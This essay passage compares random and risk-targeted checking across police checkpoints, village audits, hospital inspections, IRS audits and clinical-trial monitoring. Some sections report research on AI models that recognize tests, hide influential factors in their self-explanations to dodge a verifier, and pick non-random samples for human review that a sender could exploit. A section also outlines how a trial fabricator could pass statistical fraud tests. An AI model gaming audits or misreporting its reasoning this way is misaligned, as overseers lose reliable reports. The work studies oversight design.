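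During the campaign and the 90 days after it, nighttime accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25% across all the stations with checkpoints. (The abstract gives these figures for rotating checkpoints alone.) At the stations with rotating checkpoints, accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36%. At those with fixed checkpoints, the declines were much smaller and not statistically significant. The difference between the two policies was significant for accidents but not for deaths.

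The more often the police checked the fixed spots, the fewer drunk drivers they caught there per night. At rotating checkpoints, the number caught per night held steady. Accidents in the whole area had not fallen much, which suggests that many drivers had changed their route. A police chief who looked only at arrests might have mistaken the drop at the fixed spots for a sign that people were drinking less before driving.

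However, drunk drivers did not move to every unguarded road. After the campaign, 109 stations held one more checkpoint, at the second-best spot. At stations whose earlier checkpoints had all been at the best spot, police caught 32% fewer drunk drivers this time than at stations without a campaign, even though they had never checked this second road before. Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a fitted model of how drivers learn. In the model, drivers who meet the police on the main road conclude that the second road is probably risky too, and they soon return to the third. Drivers adapted only partially, because they didn't know how limited the checks were.

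### A certain audit of village roads

When everyone is audited, officials can't escape the audit by choosing when or where to steal, but they can still choose what to steal and how. Olken (2007, *Monitoring Corruption*) studied 608 Indonesian villages about to build roads with public money. A village normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, Olken arranged for 283 of the villages to be told that an audit was certain. Auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting, and prosecutions were rare, so the main threat was public shame.

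After the work was finished, engineers dug samples from each road to see how much material it contained, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. Olken built test roads to allow for ordinary losses, then compared each road's estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to J-PAL, a research center that summarizes such experiments.

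That is a drop of almost a third, and it came from both materials and wages. But over the same period, officials gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives. Olken reads this as suggestive evidence that one form of corruption can replace another, and J-PAL notes that audits detect nepotism less easily. If a relative really works on the road, the wage records are accurate, so an auditor who checks them against the work may find nothing wrong.

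Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. The auditors mostly found procedural problems, such as faulty paperwork, which would not have proved theft in court. That may help explain why the certainty of an audit didn't deter more of the theft.

### When the agent recognizes the test

Once people notice the inspector, a surprise visit no longer reliably shows how they usually behave. US hospitals receive unannounced visits from their accreditor, the Joint Commission, and staff know about the visit once it starts. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared older patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after, at 1,984 hospitals. Within 30 days of admission, 7.03% of patients from the inspection weeks had died, compared with 7.21%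 of the others. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. At major teaching hospitals, the rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93% during inspection weeks.

The overall effect was small and only just significant, though it was larger than 99.5% of the differences found when the researchers shuffled the inspection dates at random. The infections and safety problems they also tracked did not change significantly. According to Miller's Harvard Medical School article *Under Scrutiny*, the researchers suspect that staff were simply more vigilant under observation. That vigilance is good for patients, but it means that inspectors see a hospital in one of its better weeks.

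In 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Zou sees a similar pattern in the air data, where pollution dropped below its normal level only while it was being monitored.

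Drawing the test cars at random wouldn't have helped, because every one of them would have passed. The regulator had to measure emissions in ordinary driving or design a test that the software couldn't distinguish from it. AI models that recognize tests raise the same difficulty. Human inspectors can sometimes pose as the public. *Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India* (Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment that sent decoys to police stations to register cases. Of the experiment's five reforms, only the decoys and a training program had robust effects, although poor implementation limited the other three.

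### How long the effects last

In Rajasthan, for the 90 days after the rotating checkpoints ended, accidents at night stayed down by almost as much as during the campaign. Where the police had used only fixed checkpoints, the drop in drunk driving on the second road lasted an estimated 39 days. In the hospitals, mortality went back up after the inspectors left, and in the American counties, pollution rose on the old measurement days once the monitors closed.

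The results probably differed because people in the hospitals and counties could see that the check was over. A driver in Rajasthan who had stopped drinking and driving could not easily find out whether the police were still there. This explanation is a guess from a handful of cases, but it fits the learning model, in which drivers who stay at home get no new information about the police.

### When to announce where the checks are

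The evidence so far seems to favor secrecy, but Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, argued that whether to announce what will be checked depends on how hard it is for people to comply and for the checker to monitor them. He wrote mainly about exams and used speeding as a metaphor. He concluded that when students find learning very hard, the school should announce exactly what the test requires.

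Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and speeding on a watched mile costs $50. If they keep the locations secret, speeding costs a driver $5 per mile on average. A driver who gains $3 a mile from speeding will obey the limit on all 100 miles, but one who gains $20 will speed the whole way. If they announce the locations, both drivers will slow down on those 10 miles and speed on the other 90. If every driver is one of these two types, secrecy produces more compliance overall when more than 10% are the first type.

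The fish experiment roughly fits this argument. If a vendor works four market days a week and the $200 fine equals two weeks' earnings, an average day brings in $25. One random visit a week means a 25% chance of a visit on any market day, so the expected fine for selling hake openly is $50 a day. At those odds, vendors should hide the fish rather than sell it openly, and they did. But if hiding it avoids 70% of fines, the expected fine drops to $15 a day, and a vendor who makes more than that from hidden hake will go on selling it.

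In Rajasthan, Banerjee and colleagues estimate that drivers disliked encountering the police far more than they valued driving drunk. Lazear's argument implies that checks should then be spread out, and rotating checkpoints did reduce accidents more than fixed ones. The researchers also used their model to simulate campaigns they hadn't tried. With 20 checkpoints, the best unannounced campaign spread them over 100 days and three roads, and cut drunk driving by 67%. Announcing the start of the campaign, but not the locations, raised the reduction to 72%.

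If drivers knew from long experience how the police operate, the best unannounced campaign in the model lasted only 20 days, with 90% of the checkpoints on the main road. It cut drunk driving by 97%. The police still had to keep some checkpoints on the other two roads, because drivers would otherwise have moved there at once. These figures depend on the model, which the researchers acknowledge using far outside its original setting in some of the simulations.

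The Indonesian audits are a less direct test. A great deal of money went missing when villages had a 4% chance of an audit, and telling officials that an audit was certain reduced the amount. But Olken increased the number of audits as well as announcing them, so the experiment can't show how much money would have gone missing with the same number of audits if villages hadn't known which of them the auditors would visit.

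A checker can also concentrate checks in time while keeping the dates random. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, show that occasional periods of intense policing can be the best use of a limited budget, and find support for this in Belgian traffic data. Suppose a driver slows down only if the risk of a ticket is at least 20%, and the police have the resources for an average of 10%. If they spread their checks evenly, he never slows down. If they double the checks on a randomly chosen half of the days and do none on the rest, and he can tell which days are which, he slows down half of the time.

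These arguments are all about deterrence. A checker who wants an estimate has much less reason to announce the checks. The EPA's calendar made the air slightly cleaner on the announced days, as Lazear's argument would predict, but the monitors were meant to measure pollution. Unpredictable dates might have made the air cleaner on the other five days as well, or on no days at all, but the readings would have been representative in either case.

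## Targeted checks and the need for some random ones

A checker who draws purely at random spends most of her time on items with nothing wrong. The IRS can't audit enough returns to work that way. In fiscal year 2025 it processed 271.4 million tax returns and other forms but closed only 497,621 audits, according to its *SOI Tax Stats*. So it concentrates its audits where it expects to find the most unpaid tax. The IRS's *Compliance presence* puts the audit rate for tax year 2021 at 6.6% for people who reported at least $10 million of income, and at 0.9% for those who reported between $1 million and $5 million.

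Targeting has two drawbacks. People can learn which features make an item look risky and avoid them, and the checker loses her unbiased estimate of the defect rate.

### What a risk score gains and loses

Suppose software gives each document in the earlier lot of 10,000 a risk score, and the 1,000 documents with the highest scores contain 80 of the lot's 100 defects. If the reviewer reads 300 of those 1,000, she finds 24 defects on average, compared with 3 in a random sample of the same size from the whole lot.

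But 24 out of 300 is 8%, and the true defect rate is 1%. She can guess that 8% is too high for the whole lot, but she can't tell by how much, because she hasn't read any of the other 9,000 documents. In this example they contain 20 defects. If they contained 900, she would have found the same 24 defects, and the true rate would have been 9.8%.

An agent that learns how the score works can move all 100 defects into documents with low scores, and the reviewer will then find none of them. HealthSouth's accountants did something similar when they kept false entries below the auditors' threshold.

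She can protect herself with a *random floor*, a part of her checking budget that she reserves for items drawn at random, regardless of the agent's reports or the risk score. The table shows the effects of different floors with a budget of 300 readings.

| High-scoring documents read | Documents drawn at random | Defects found on average if the score works | Chance of finding any defect if the agent avoids high scores |
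|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 24.0 | 0% |
| 270 | 30 | 21.9 | 26% |
| 240 | 60 | 19.8 | 45% |
| 150 | 150 | 13.5 | 78% |
| 0 | 300 | 3.0 | 95% |

With a floor of 30 random documents per lot, she gives up about two of the 24 defects. This is weak protection for a single lot, since she would miss the evasion three times out of four. But if the agent delivers ten such lots and avoids high scores in all of them, she will read 300 random documents and have a 95% chance of seeing at least one defect.

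For an unbiased estimate, every document needs a known chance of selection above zero, but the chances don't have to be equal. The reviewer could read a random 240 of the 1,000 high-scoring documents and a random 60 of the other 9,000. Each defect she finds in the first group then counts as about 4 defects, and each one in the second group counts as 150. The estimate is right on average, but it varies a lot from sample to sample, because a single defect among the 60 raises the estimated defect rate for the whole lot by 1.5 percentage points.

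The floor also keeps the score up to date. If she uses the score to choose everything she reads, she never collects examples of the defects it misses.

### How the IRS combines the two

The IRS runs random research audits alongside its targeted ones for these reasons. It also uses the results of the random audits to estimate improper tax credit payments, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

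The research sample has shrunk from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2006 to 2015, and usually 4,000 since then. The IRS blames declining resources. It has also changed how it chooses the returns. For tax year 2021, AI models scored every return for risk. The IRS then drew 1,500 returns at random from groups that together covered all individual returns and were designed to make new kinds of errors more likely to turn up. It chose the other 2,500 because the models predicted that an audit would change the tax bill by a large amount.

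Only the 1,500 are a random floor in the sense used here, and they are equal to about 0.3% of the number of audits the IRS closed in 2025. That can be enough for an estimate, but a taxpayer whose return looks safe has practically no reason to fear a research audit.

The IRS's random sample has shrunk from 14,200 returns to 1,500. This makes the margin of error about three times as wide if nothing else changes, although the IRS hopes that better grouping of returns will make up for some of the difference. The loss of precision is most obvious for small groups. The sample used to include more than 2,500 returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500.

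According to GAO, the IRS plans to judge the new method partly by how many audits lead to no change in tax and how large the changes are. These measures are sensible for the targeted returns but poor for the random returns. A random sample will include many people who owe nothing more, and the IRS needs to include them to find out how common errors are. The plan also compares the number of "no change" audits with the number the models predicted, which seems a better test.

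Random selection can't make up for what the auditors overlook. For tax years 2014 to 2016, the research audits implied that individuals underreported their tax by $145 billion a year. The estimate rose to $278 billion after the IRS adjusted statistically for errors its auditors had missed. In a trial with very high-income returns, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally spotted different potential problems than the research auditors did.

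The results also go out of date. According to GAO, the IRS projected a total tax gap of $688 billion for tax year 2021, but the IRS generally assumed that people still complied at the rates it had found for 2014 to 2016. That assumption gets riskier when the amount of auditing changes, as it has. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audit revenue fell by $3.5 billion in fiscal 2025, when the agency shed thousands of auditors and other staff.

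### When the agent's own report steers the check

A checker can also target whatever the agent says is important. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects the explanations that AI models give for their answers.

A model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input ("factor") influenced the answer. If the question is which of two candidates a manager will hire, the factors include the candidates' identity, their qualifications and the job's requirements. A verifier can test a rating by changing that factor a few times and asking the question again after each change. If one change in three produces a different answer, the measured influence is 1/3. For each tested factor, the model loses points equal to the squared difference between its rating and the measured influence.

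Testing every factor would take too many queries, so the verifier has to choose which ones to test. If it tests them in proportion to the importance the model gives them, the model can benefit from hiding factors.

Suppose changing either of two factors changes the answer half of the time. The verifier has the budget to test one of them with three changes. An honest model rates both at 0.5. Three changes can't alter the answer exactly half of the time, so the honest model loses 0.083 points on average by chance alone. A model that rates both factors at 0 avoids the test and loses nothing.

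If the verifier picks the factor at random, the honest model still loses 0.083, but the model that rates both factors at 0 now loses 0.333. If only some tests are random, the dishonest model loses 0.333 times the share that are, so honesty is better once that share exceeds 25%. With ten changes per test instead of three, the honest model loses less by chance, and a random share of just over 9% is enough. If a factor always changes the answer, a model that honestly rates it 1 never loses anything, so any random share above zero is enough.

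In this setup, the verifier leaves her tests unused when the model rates everything at 0. She could spend them on random factors, but a model could still rate one clear-cut factor honestly, draw all the tests to it, and hide the other factors.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the best response of a purely self-interested agent, using influences measured in 4,000 answers by real models. When the verifier tested factors in proportion to their ratings, the agent hid 36.9% of all factors, presumably almost all the ones that mattered, by rating them at zero. When the researchers added a bonus for each reported factor that the verifier tested, the agent gave weight to 63.1% of all factors even though those factors had no influence.

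With purely random tests, the agent reported every factor truthfully. With a 10% random floor, about 98% of its reports were truthful. The proof compares honesty only with hiding everything, so the case against partial hiding depends on these calculations.

They also tested five real models, three from the Qwen family and two from DeepSeek. Each model got a description of the testing rule and a menu of possible reports. When the menu showed the expected reward for each report, the models overwhelmingly chose to hide everything under the proportional rule and to tell the truth under the random one. But picking the largest number from a list is little evidence of whether a model would discover the incentive for itself. When the menu left out the rewards, the models adapted much less. Over repeated rounds with feedback, though, they hid more under the proportional rule, and the two strongest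 models did so most clearly.

A minimum share of random checks is useful even if models never learn to exploit the rule for targeting checks, because models also make unintentional mistakes when they describe themselves. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied that a text didn't contain the answer. Changing any one of the text's ten paragraphs altered that reply, but the model had rated only one paragraph as important. A verifier who followed its ratings would never have tested the other nine.

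### When targeting by report works

Das and colleagues view targeting more favorably in the model of benefit claims mentioned earlier. The office commits in advance to an audit rate for each kind of claim, and the best rates rise with the size of the payment. Claims for the lowest payment need almost no audits.

In one of Das and colleagues' examples, half of the claimants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4. A person entitled to 1 gets 1 by telling the truth and 2 − 4*p* on average by lying, where *p* is the audit rate for the larger claim. Lying is therefore more profitable than telling the truth when *p* is below 25%.

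Setting the audit rate slightly too low increases both the number of audits and the number of false claims. With 10,000 claimants and an audit rate of 26%, everybody tells the truth, 5,000 people claim the larger payment, and the office carries out 1,300 audits. At 24%, everybody claims the larger payment, so the office carries out 2,400 audits and faces 5,000 false claims.

A fixed budget can also give people a reason to lie if they expect others to lie. Suppose the office can afford 2,000 audits. If everybody is honest, it can audit 40% of the 5,000 larger claims, which is enough to deter lying. But if all 10,000 people claim the larger payment, each faces an audit risk of only 20%, and lying becomes profitable. Das and colleagues prove that no audit rule can exclude this outcome in the example unless the budget exceeds 2,500 audits, even though the office would need only about 1,250 if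 everybody were honest.

The office could also wait until the claims are in and adjust its audit rates to the mix it sees. This can't guarantee a better result than the best fixed list of rates if the office pays for each audit and has no fixed budget, penalties grow no faster in proportion than payments, and no single claimant noticeably affects the mix. That is because claimants care only about the rates they end up facing, and a fixed list can set those same rates. To find the best list, the office has to know how many people are entitled to each payment. If it doesn't, Das and colleagues offer a method that learns from experience, and its average shortfall shrinks over time.

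Because the office commits to its rates, unlike the inspector in the simple inspection game, higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help it.

These results don't contradict those of Zhang and colleagues. A claimant has to ask for less money to avoid an audit, so the claims that escape scrutiny aren't worth lying about, but a model loses nothing by rating a factor at zero.

*Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees* (Yim, 2009) relies on the same feature in a model of tax audits. The tax office flags every return that reports a low income and audits a random sample of the flagged returns, up to a fixed limit. When there are many taxpayers, it can keep far fewer auditors available than it would need to audit every flagged return. This works because taxpayers in the model can cheat only by reporting a low income, which always gets them flagged.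 Real taxpayers can sometimes cheat without being flagged, and a random sample of flagged returns will never include them.

Das and colleagues also assume that an audit always exposes a false claim, and they leave imperfect audits to future work. That assumption seems to matter in practice, since the IRS's adjustment for errors its auditors missed was $133 billion.

### Who should make the draw

An organization that uses AI models to handle the work might also let one of them choose the random sample. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this with four models in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*. The models had to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, chosen at random regardless of content. They saw one request at a time, each with a long random identifier of digits and the letters a to f, which can be read as one large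 number.

The target was ten out of 1,008 requests. Gemini 3.8 Flash selected none, Claude Sonnet 5 two, GPT-6 Luna four, and GPT-6 Sol nine. But five of GPT-6 Sol's nine were among the six requests whose identifiers fell in the lowest 1% of the possible range, and the other four were among 13 whose identifiers ended in similarly low digits. In a new batch of 1,008, it selected 17 of the 18 requests with identifiers in the lowest 1% and nothing else.

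A manager who looked only at the rate would have been happiest with GPT-6 Sol. But a sender who knew the pattern and could choose identifiers could give every bad request a high one and avoid review. (Ezaki and colleagues didn't test such an attack.)

The pattern can also cause trouble without an attacker. Many systems issue identifiers that begin with the time of creation, so identifiers from the same day are close together in the range. Those created in September 2026 were about 0.64% of the way up the range. When Ezaki and colleagues used such identifiers, GPT-6 Sol selected 37 of 48 requests under a 1% policy and none under a 0.5% policy. When they wrote the same identifiers with hyphens, it selected none under either policy.

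Stricter instructions didn't help. When the researchers told the models not to use the identifier or any other part of the request, none of the four selected anything in 96 attempts.

The models did much better when the researchers put a random number next to each request, even without saying what it was for. In a batch of 1,008 requests, six had a number below 1%, and all four models selected all six. Depending on the model, between 1,004 and 1,008 of the answers agreed with the number. Six requests are too few to show that the models would reliably pick out rare cases over long use.

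The random draw should therefore be made by a trusted program whose output neither the senders nor the model can influence or foresee. Ezaki and colleagues suggest having such a program give the model a new random number for each decision. They also mention a simpler option, which they didn't test, of letting the program make the selection itself. That would avoid the few remaining mistakes, such as the four requests that Gemini sent to review even though their numbers were too high.

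## Clinical trials: checking every record or checking by risk

Drug companies long avoided choosing between random and targeted checks by checking every record. In a clinical trial, hospitals and medical practices (the *sites*) treat the patients and report the results on forms to the *sponsor*, usually the company that makes the drug. In *source data verification*, a monitor visits each site and compares the forms with the original records, such as patients' charts and laboratory reports. If a patient's blood pressure is 142 in the chart but 124 on the form, the monitor asks the site to correct the form.

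*Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) points out that no rule required sponsors to verify every item. But the international guideline on good clinical practice recommended site visits. That advice and several prominent fraud cases made intensive visits standard from the 1990s, at least in industry trials, according to *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018). Sponsors may also have found it easier to defend checking everything than choosing what to leave out.

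Checking every record is expensive. Visits devoted mainly to verification can account for up to a quarter of a trial's cost. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* describes a cancer trial with 63 sites whose data had to be verified afterwards for a drug application. Monitors spent 594 working days on the verification, or about 1.2 days per patient.

### Watching every site and visiting some

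A sponsor that uses *risk-based monitoring* first identifies the data and procedures in which errors could endanger patients or change the trial's result. Consent, the main outcome and serious side effects usually qualify, while a patient's height at the third visit probably doesn't. The sponsor then sets tolerance limits and investigates if the trial exceeds them. It might allow up to 5% of patients to lack a measurement of the main outcome. Staff in a central office follow the data from all sites, and monitors visit the sites that stand out. In the trials that Stenning and colleagues studied, a site could stand out if more than 5% of its data were missing or in question, or if it had sent in less than 80% of the forms due and more than 20 were overdue.

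Regulators encouraged the change. In 2013 the FDA, the US drug regulator, said that focusing monitoring on the most critical data and processes was more likely to protect patients than routinely visiting every site and verifying all data (Outsourcing-Pharma, *Analysis finds 100% SDV has minimal impact on overall data quality*, 2014). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also endorsed the approach that year. *Monitoring in practice*, a survey by Love, Yorke-Edwards and colleagues (2020), found that by late 2018, 36 of 37 British academic trials units used central monitoring to guide or supplement their visits.

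The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug makers agree on common rules, added risk-based monitoring to its good clinical practice guideline, E6, in 2016. It adopted the third revision, E6(R3), in January 2025. Under this version, sponsors should identify the factors critical to a trial's quality, set acceptable ranges for them and monitor in proportion to the risks. It took effect in the European Union in July 2025, and the FDA published it as guidance that September.

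### How much the full check changed

Sheetz and colleagues analyzed 1,168 completed trials for TransCelerate, an organization of drug companies. Sites changed only 3.7% of the data for any reason after first entering them. In the median trial, verification led to corrections in 1.1% of the data. The researchers attributed a correction to verification if the site made it while a monitor's question was open, or soon after a monitor's check when no other question was pending. This may overstate the effect, because other reviewers might have caught some of these errors later.

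Monitors' visits to sites may matter more for side effects. A central office can see that a blood pressure is missing from a form, but not that a site never reported a patient's headache. In the median trial, sites entered 11.8% of side effects and other adverse events, and 3.6% of serious events, within a week after a monitor had checked the relevant patient visit. Some of these reports were probably just late, not prompted by the check.

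Drug companies save money if they verify less, and three of the ten researchers worked for Medidata, which sells software for trials. A bigger limitation is that the sites expected monitors to check their work, so the 1.1% correction rate doesn't show how careful the sites would have been without that expectation.

*Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification*, published in 2025, reports on a trial that tested 11 drugs during the Covid pandemic. After the trial's treatment groups had closed, a funder asked for verification, and monitors checked the data of 333 of the 1,111 patients. They found errors in 0.36% of 340,532 entries. This low rate is reassuring because the sites presumably didn't expect this check when they entered the data.

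### Randomized comparisons

The ADAMON study, reported in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017), randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 non-commercial trials to extensive or risk-adapted monitoring. Under extensive monitoring, monitors verified all data for all patients. Under risk-adapted monitoring, they generally still checked that every patient existed and had consented, but verified other key data for as few as 20% of patients. Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as much time on site.

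Independent auditors who didn't know which method a site had received then examined the files of 1,618 patients for serious violations in consent, eligibility, treatment, measurement of outcomes and reporting of serious adverse events. They found at least one violation for 64% of patients at the extensively monitored sites and 59% at the others. After adjustment for differences between trials and sites, the two methods did about equally well. Based on the 95% confidence interval, extensive monitoring could have reduced the share of patients with a violation by at most 8.2 percentage points.

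Many of these violations, such as undated consent forms or doctors ignoring a complicated rule for adjusting the dose, had little to do with copying errors. Brosteanu and colleagues partly blame needlessly complex trial rules. Extensive monitoring may, however, have helped get serious adverse events reported. Of the events that sites reported late or not at all, 18% remained unreported under extensive monitoring, compared with 31% under the lighter method.

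OPTIMON, a French study, compared the drug industry's usual monitoring with monitoring based on the level of risk to patients. Its registry entry, copied in Veeva's *Optimisation of monitoring for clinical research studies*, gives a planned size of 1,800 patients. Cochrane's 2021 review, *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, pooled ADAMON and OPTIMON. The risk of a serious finding under risk-based monitoring was 1.03 times the risk under extensive monitoring (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33). The pooled result adds little to ADAMON's because one of the two studies was very imprecise.

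A third experiment tested whether to visit trial sites at all. *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues, 2020) studied the sites of START, an international trial of HIV treatment. All sites had central monitoring and checked their own work, and a random half also received annual visits. Cochrane reports serious findings for 6.4% of patients at the visited sites and 3.8% at the others, presumably because visitors noticed problems that the other checks missed. None of the missed problems seriously affected patients' safety or the trial's validity. The visits cost about $2 million extra. With 4,371 patients split roughly in half, that is around $36,000 for each additional patient with a serious finding, although Cochrane has very little confidence in the cost estimate.

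### Sites that raise no alarm

If monitors visit only the sites that stand out, the sponsor has to be able to tell which sites have problems. Stenning and colleagues tested whether this is possible in the TEMPER study, using three large cancer trials. They paired 42 sites that had shown warning signs, or "triggers", with 42 similar sites that had shown few or none, and sent monitors to both groups.

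The monitors found at least one serious problem unknown to the central office at 88% of the triggered sites and 81% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of the problems concerned *re-consent*, where a site had been slow to have patients sign an updated form. Excluding re-consent problems, the figures were 86% and 60%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the triggered visits also had more staff, who checked more consent forms, so extra effort may explain part of that difference.

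The triggers therefore seem to have had some value, but sites they did not flag were still far from safe. The researchers could learn this only by visiting sites they would otherwise have skipped, which is also an argument for a minimum rate of random visits. Cochrane combined two studies of triggered visits and found a ratio of 1.83 in their favor, but with a confidence interval from 0.51 to 6.55.

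### When the original record is false too

Verification can reveal differences between a trial form and a patient's chart, but the two may match perfectly if someone invented both. Full verification is therefore a weak defense against anyone who can also write the chart, even though it became standard partly in response to fraud. *Source data verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, a review of the method, criticizes the assumption that data must be correct because they agree with the source.

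In 2001 and 2002, the drug company Aventis ran a safety study of its antibiotic Ketek, with a planned 24,000 patients. Anne Kirkman Campbell, a doctor with a solo practice in rural Alabama, enrolled 407 patients in about three months. In a notice to her, the FDA (2007) described evidence that more than 200 of them had never taken part and that one didn't exist. Prosecutors also accused her of substituting one person's blood for another's. She pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud, over the form for the nonexistent patient, and was sentenced to 57 months in prison.

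Aventis had hired a company called PPD to monitor the sites. The plan was to verify the data of 25% of patients, but by March 2002 the two companies had verified only 49 of the 407, or 12%, according to the FDA's *Warning Letter* (2007) to Aventis's successor. The main problem was recognizing false records and acting on them, not the small sample. If the monitors had drawn those 49 patients at random, about 24 would have been people who never took part, and the chance of drawing none would have been practically zero.

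The monitors did notice many irregularities. On many days the practice had registered 10 to 15 or more patients seconds to a minute apart, and most of these bursts happened while the office was closed for lunch. None of the first 360 patients had reported an adverse event. One patient's signature on a consent form looked like the study coordinator's handwriting. PPD warned Aventis that the laboratory results were "so uniform as to potentially be the same sample".

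The companies mostly responded as they might have to honest mistakes. They retrained the staff, asked the doctor for explanations and filed more than 125 memos about departures from the rules. This might have worked at a disorganized practice, but it gave a dishonest one more time. Aventis also had a statistician look at the laboratory results. He couldn't settle on a definition of "similar" results, so he compared the variation at this site with the variation at the two other sites with the most patients. The doctor's results varied less within a day than he expected, but so did those from one of the other sites. He concluded that a systematic pattern was unlikely. The FDA objected that the other site might have had the same problem.

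He also looked at birth dates, because people who invent dates tend to favor certain digits, and found nothing obvious. As the FDA pointed out, the dates could have belonged to real people who weren't in the study.

Evidence from outside the practice could have been more useful. If someone independent had asked ten randomly chosen patients whether they had taken part, the chance that all ten would truthfully say yes would have been about one in 1,000. But sponsors don't normally learn patients' names, so such a check would need special arrangements.

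### Looking for invented data

Central statistical monitoring compares each site's data with data from all the other sites. It assumes that sites should produce similar data, apart from chance and real differences between their patients. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* (Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues, 2025) reviews the methods.

One test checks for *digit preference*. If the last digits of a site's blood pressure readings are evenly spread, about 40 of 200 readings will end in 0 or 5. A count of 70 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. But a nurse who rounds her readings would also produce an excess of 0s and 5s, so the statistician has to compare sites and then find out how each one measures blood pressure.

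Another test is for too little variance. People who make up measurements tend to stay close to the average and forget how much real patients differ. Suppose blood pressure has a standard deviation of 18 across the trial but only 9 among the 50 patients at one site. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the probability of a spread this small arising by chance is less than one in a million. With only five patients, it would be 9%. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* likewise notes that statistical monitoring needs enough data from each site.

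Statisticians also check whether a patient's measurements are plausible together. A height of 190 cm is ordinary and so is a weight of 50 kg, but few patients have both. Someone who invents each value separately may fail to reproduce such correlations. Copying a patient's values from one visit to the next with small changes makes repeated measurements agree too well. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials* (Kirkwood and Hackshaw, 2011) also includes checks for visits dated on weekends and holidays.

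### How well the tests work

de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, tried this on a stroke trial from around 1990 with 7,040 patients at 60 sites. One site had enrolled 438 patients, most of whom were real people with the right disease who never received the trial drugs. The analysts didn't know which site it was or what had happened there.

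The analysis combined the results of 838 tests on each site into one score. The score is the negative base-10 logarithm of an overall *p*-value, so a score above 1.3 means a *p*-value below 0.05. Five sites scored above 1.3, and the fraudulent site had the second-highest score, 4.14. It had reported no minor side effects, and its patients' blood pressure and laboratory results varied too little. The analysis would have flagged the site in May 1991, with only a quarter of its data, about a year before the trial's own staff began a detailed statistical assessment.

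The site with the highest score was honest but had unusually old and sick patients. The other three had *p*-values of about 0.03. With 60 sites and a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about three such alarms. A high score is therefore a good reason to investigate a site but poor proof of fraud. In the stroke trial, blood tests proved the fraud because the drug concentrations didn't match the prescribed doses.

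This is an impressive result for one site, but the researchers used data that had already been cleaned, and several of them are affiliated with CluePoints, a company that sells such software. Of the 13 papers on established methods that Fronc and colleagues tabulated, only three used unaltered data from real trials with known fraud, and two of those analyzed this same stroke trial. The others used simulated or modified data, or data in which nobody knew whether there was fraud. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, says that central statistical monitoring has improved several indicators of data quality, but improving data quality is different from catching fabricators.

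Checks that flag whole trials can also raise false alarms. *Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials* (2026) simulated honest trials of diabetes drugs and flagged those with unusual variances. With 250 patients per group and a drug that had no effect, the rule wrongly flagged less than 1% of the trials. In an extreme case where half of the patients responded strongly to the drug, it wrongly flagged 18.5%.

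### A fabricator who knows the tests

The investigator in the stroke trial had little reason to expect 838 statistical tests. A fabricator who expects them can start with real people, as happened in both fraud cases, and use their actual birth dates, heights and weights. A short program can then generate measurements with a realistic spread, plausible correlations and random last digits. The fabricator would also report an ordinary number of side effects and avoid registering patients during lunch hours.

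A site that invents patients would benefit from keeping its total number of patients modest, since one of the TEMPER trials treated more than 30 at a site as a warning sign. The warnings for slow or incomplete paperwork would be fairly easy to avoid, because the site can record every invented patient's appointments as kept and submit the forms on time.

The fabricator does have to guess what the other sites' data look like, because only the central office sees them all. The sponsor can also keep some of its tests secret. De Viron and colleagues suggest that fraud may become rarer if investigators know that sponsors use such techniques. That is plausible, but if sponsors later detect less fraud, they won't know from the statistics alone whether investigators have become more honest or better at passing the tests.

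The comparison also fails if too many sites have the same problem. De Viron and colleagues warn that the method may miss unusual data when more than 20% of the data are affected. In the Ketek study, the FDA considered the data from four of the eight sites it inspected unreliable, though those eight may not have been typical. Aventis's statistician found that a suspicious site can look normal when compared with another suspicious one.

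### What the comparisons leave open about fraud

The monitoring studies counted problems that people could recognize in the records. If a site had invented a patient and forged a consistent set of documents, ADAMON's auditors could have recorded that patient as having no violations, which would have made the site look better than honest sites.

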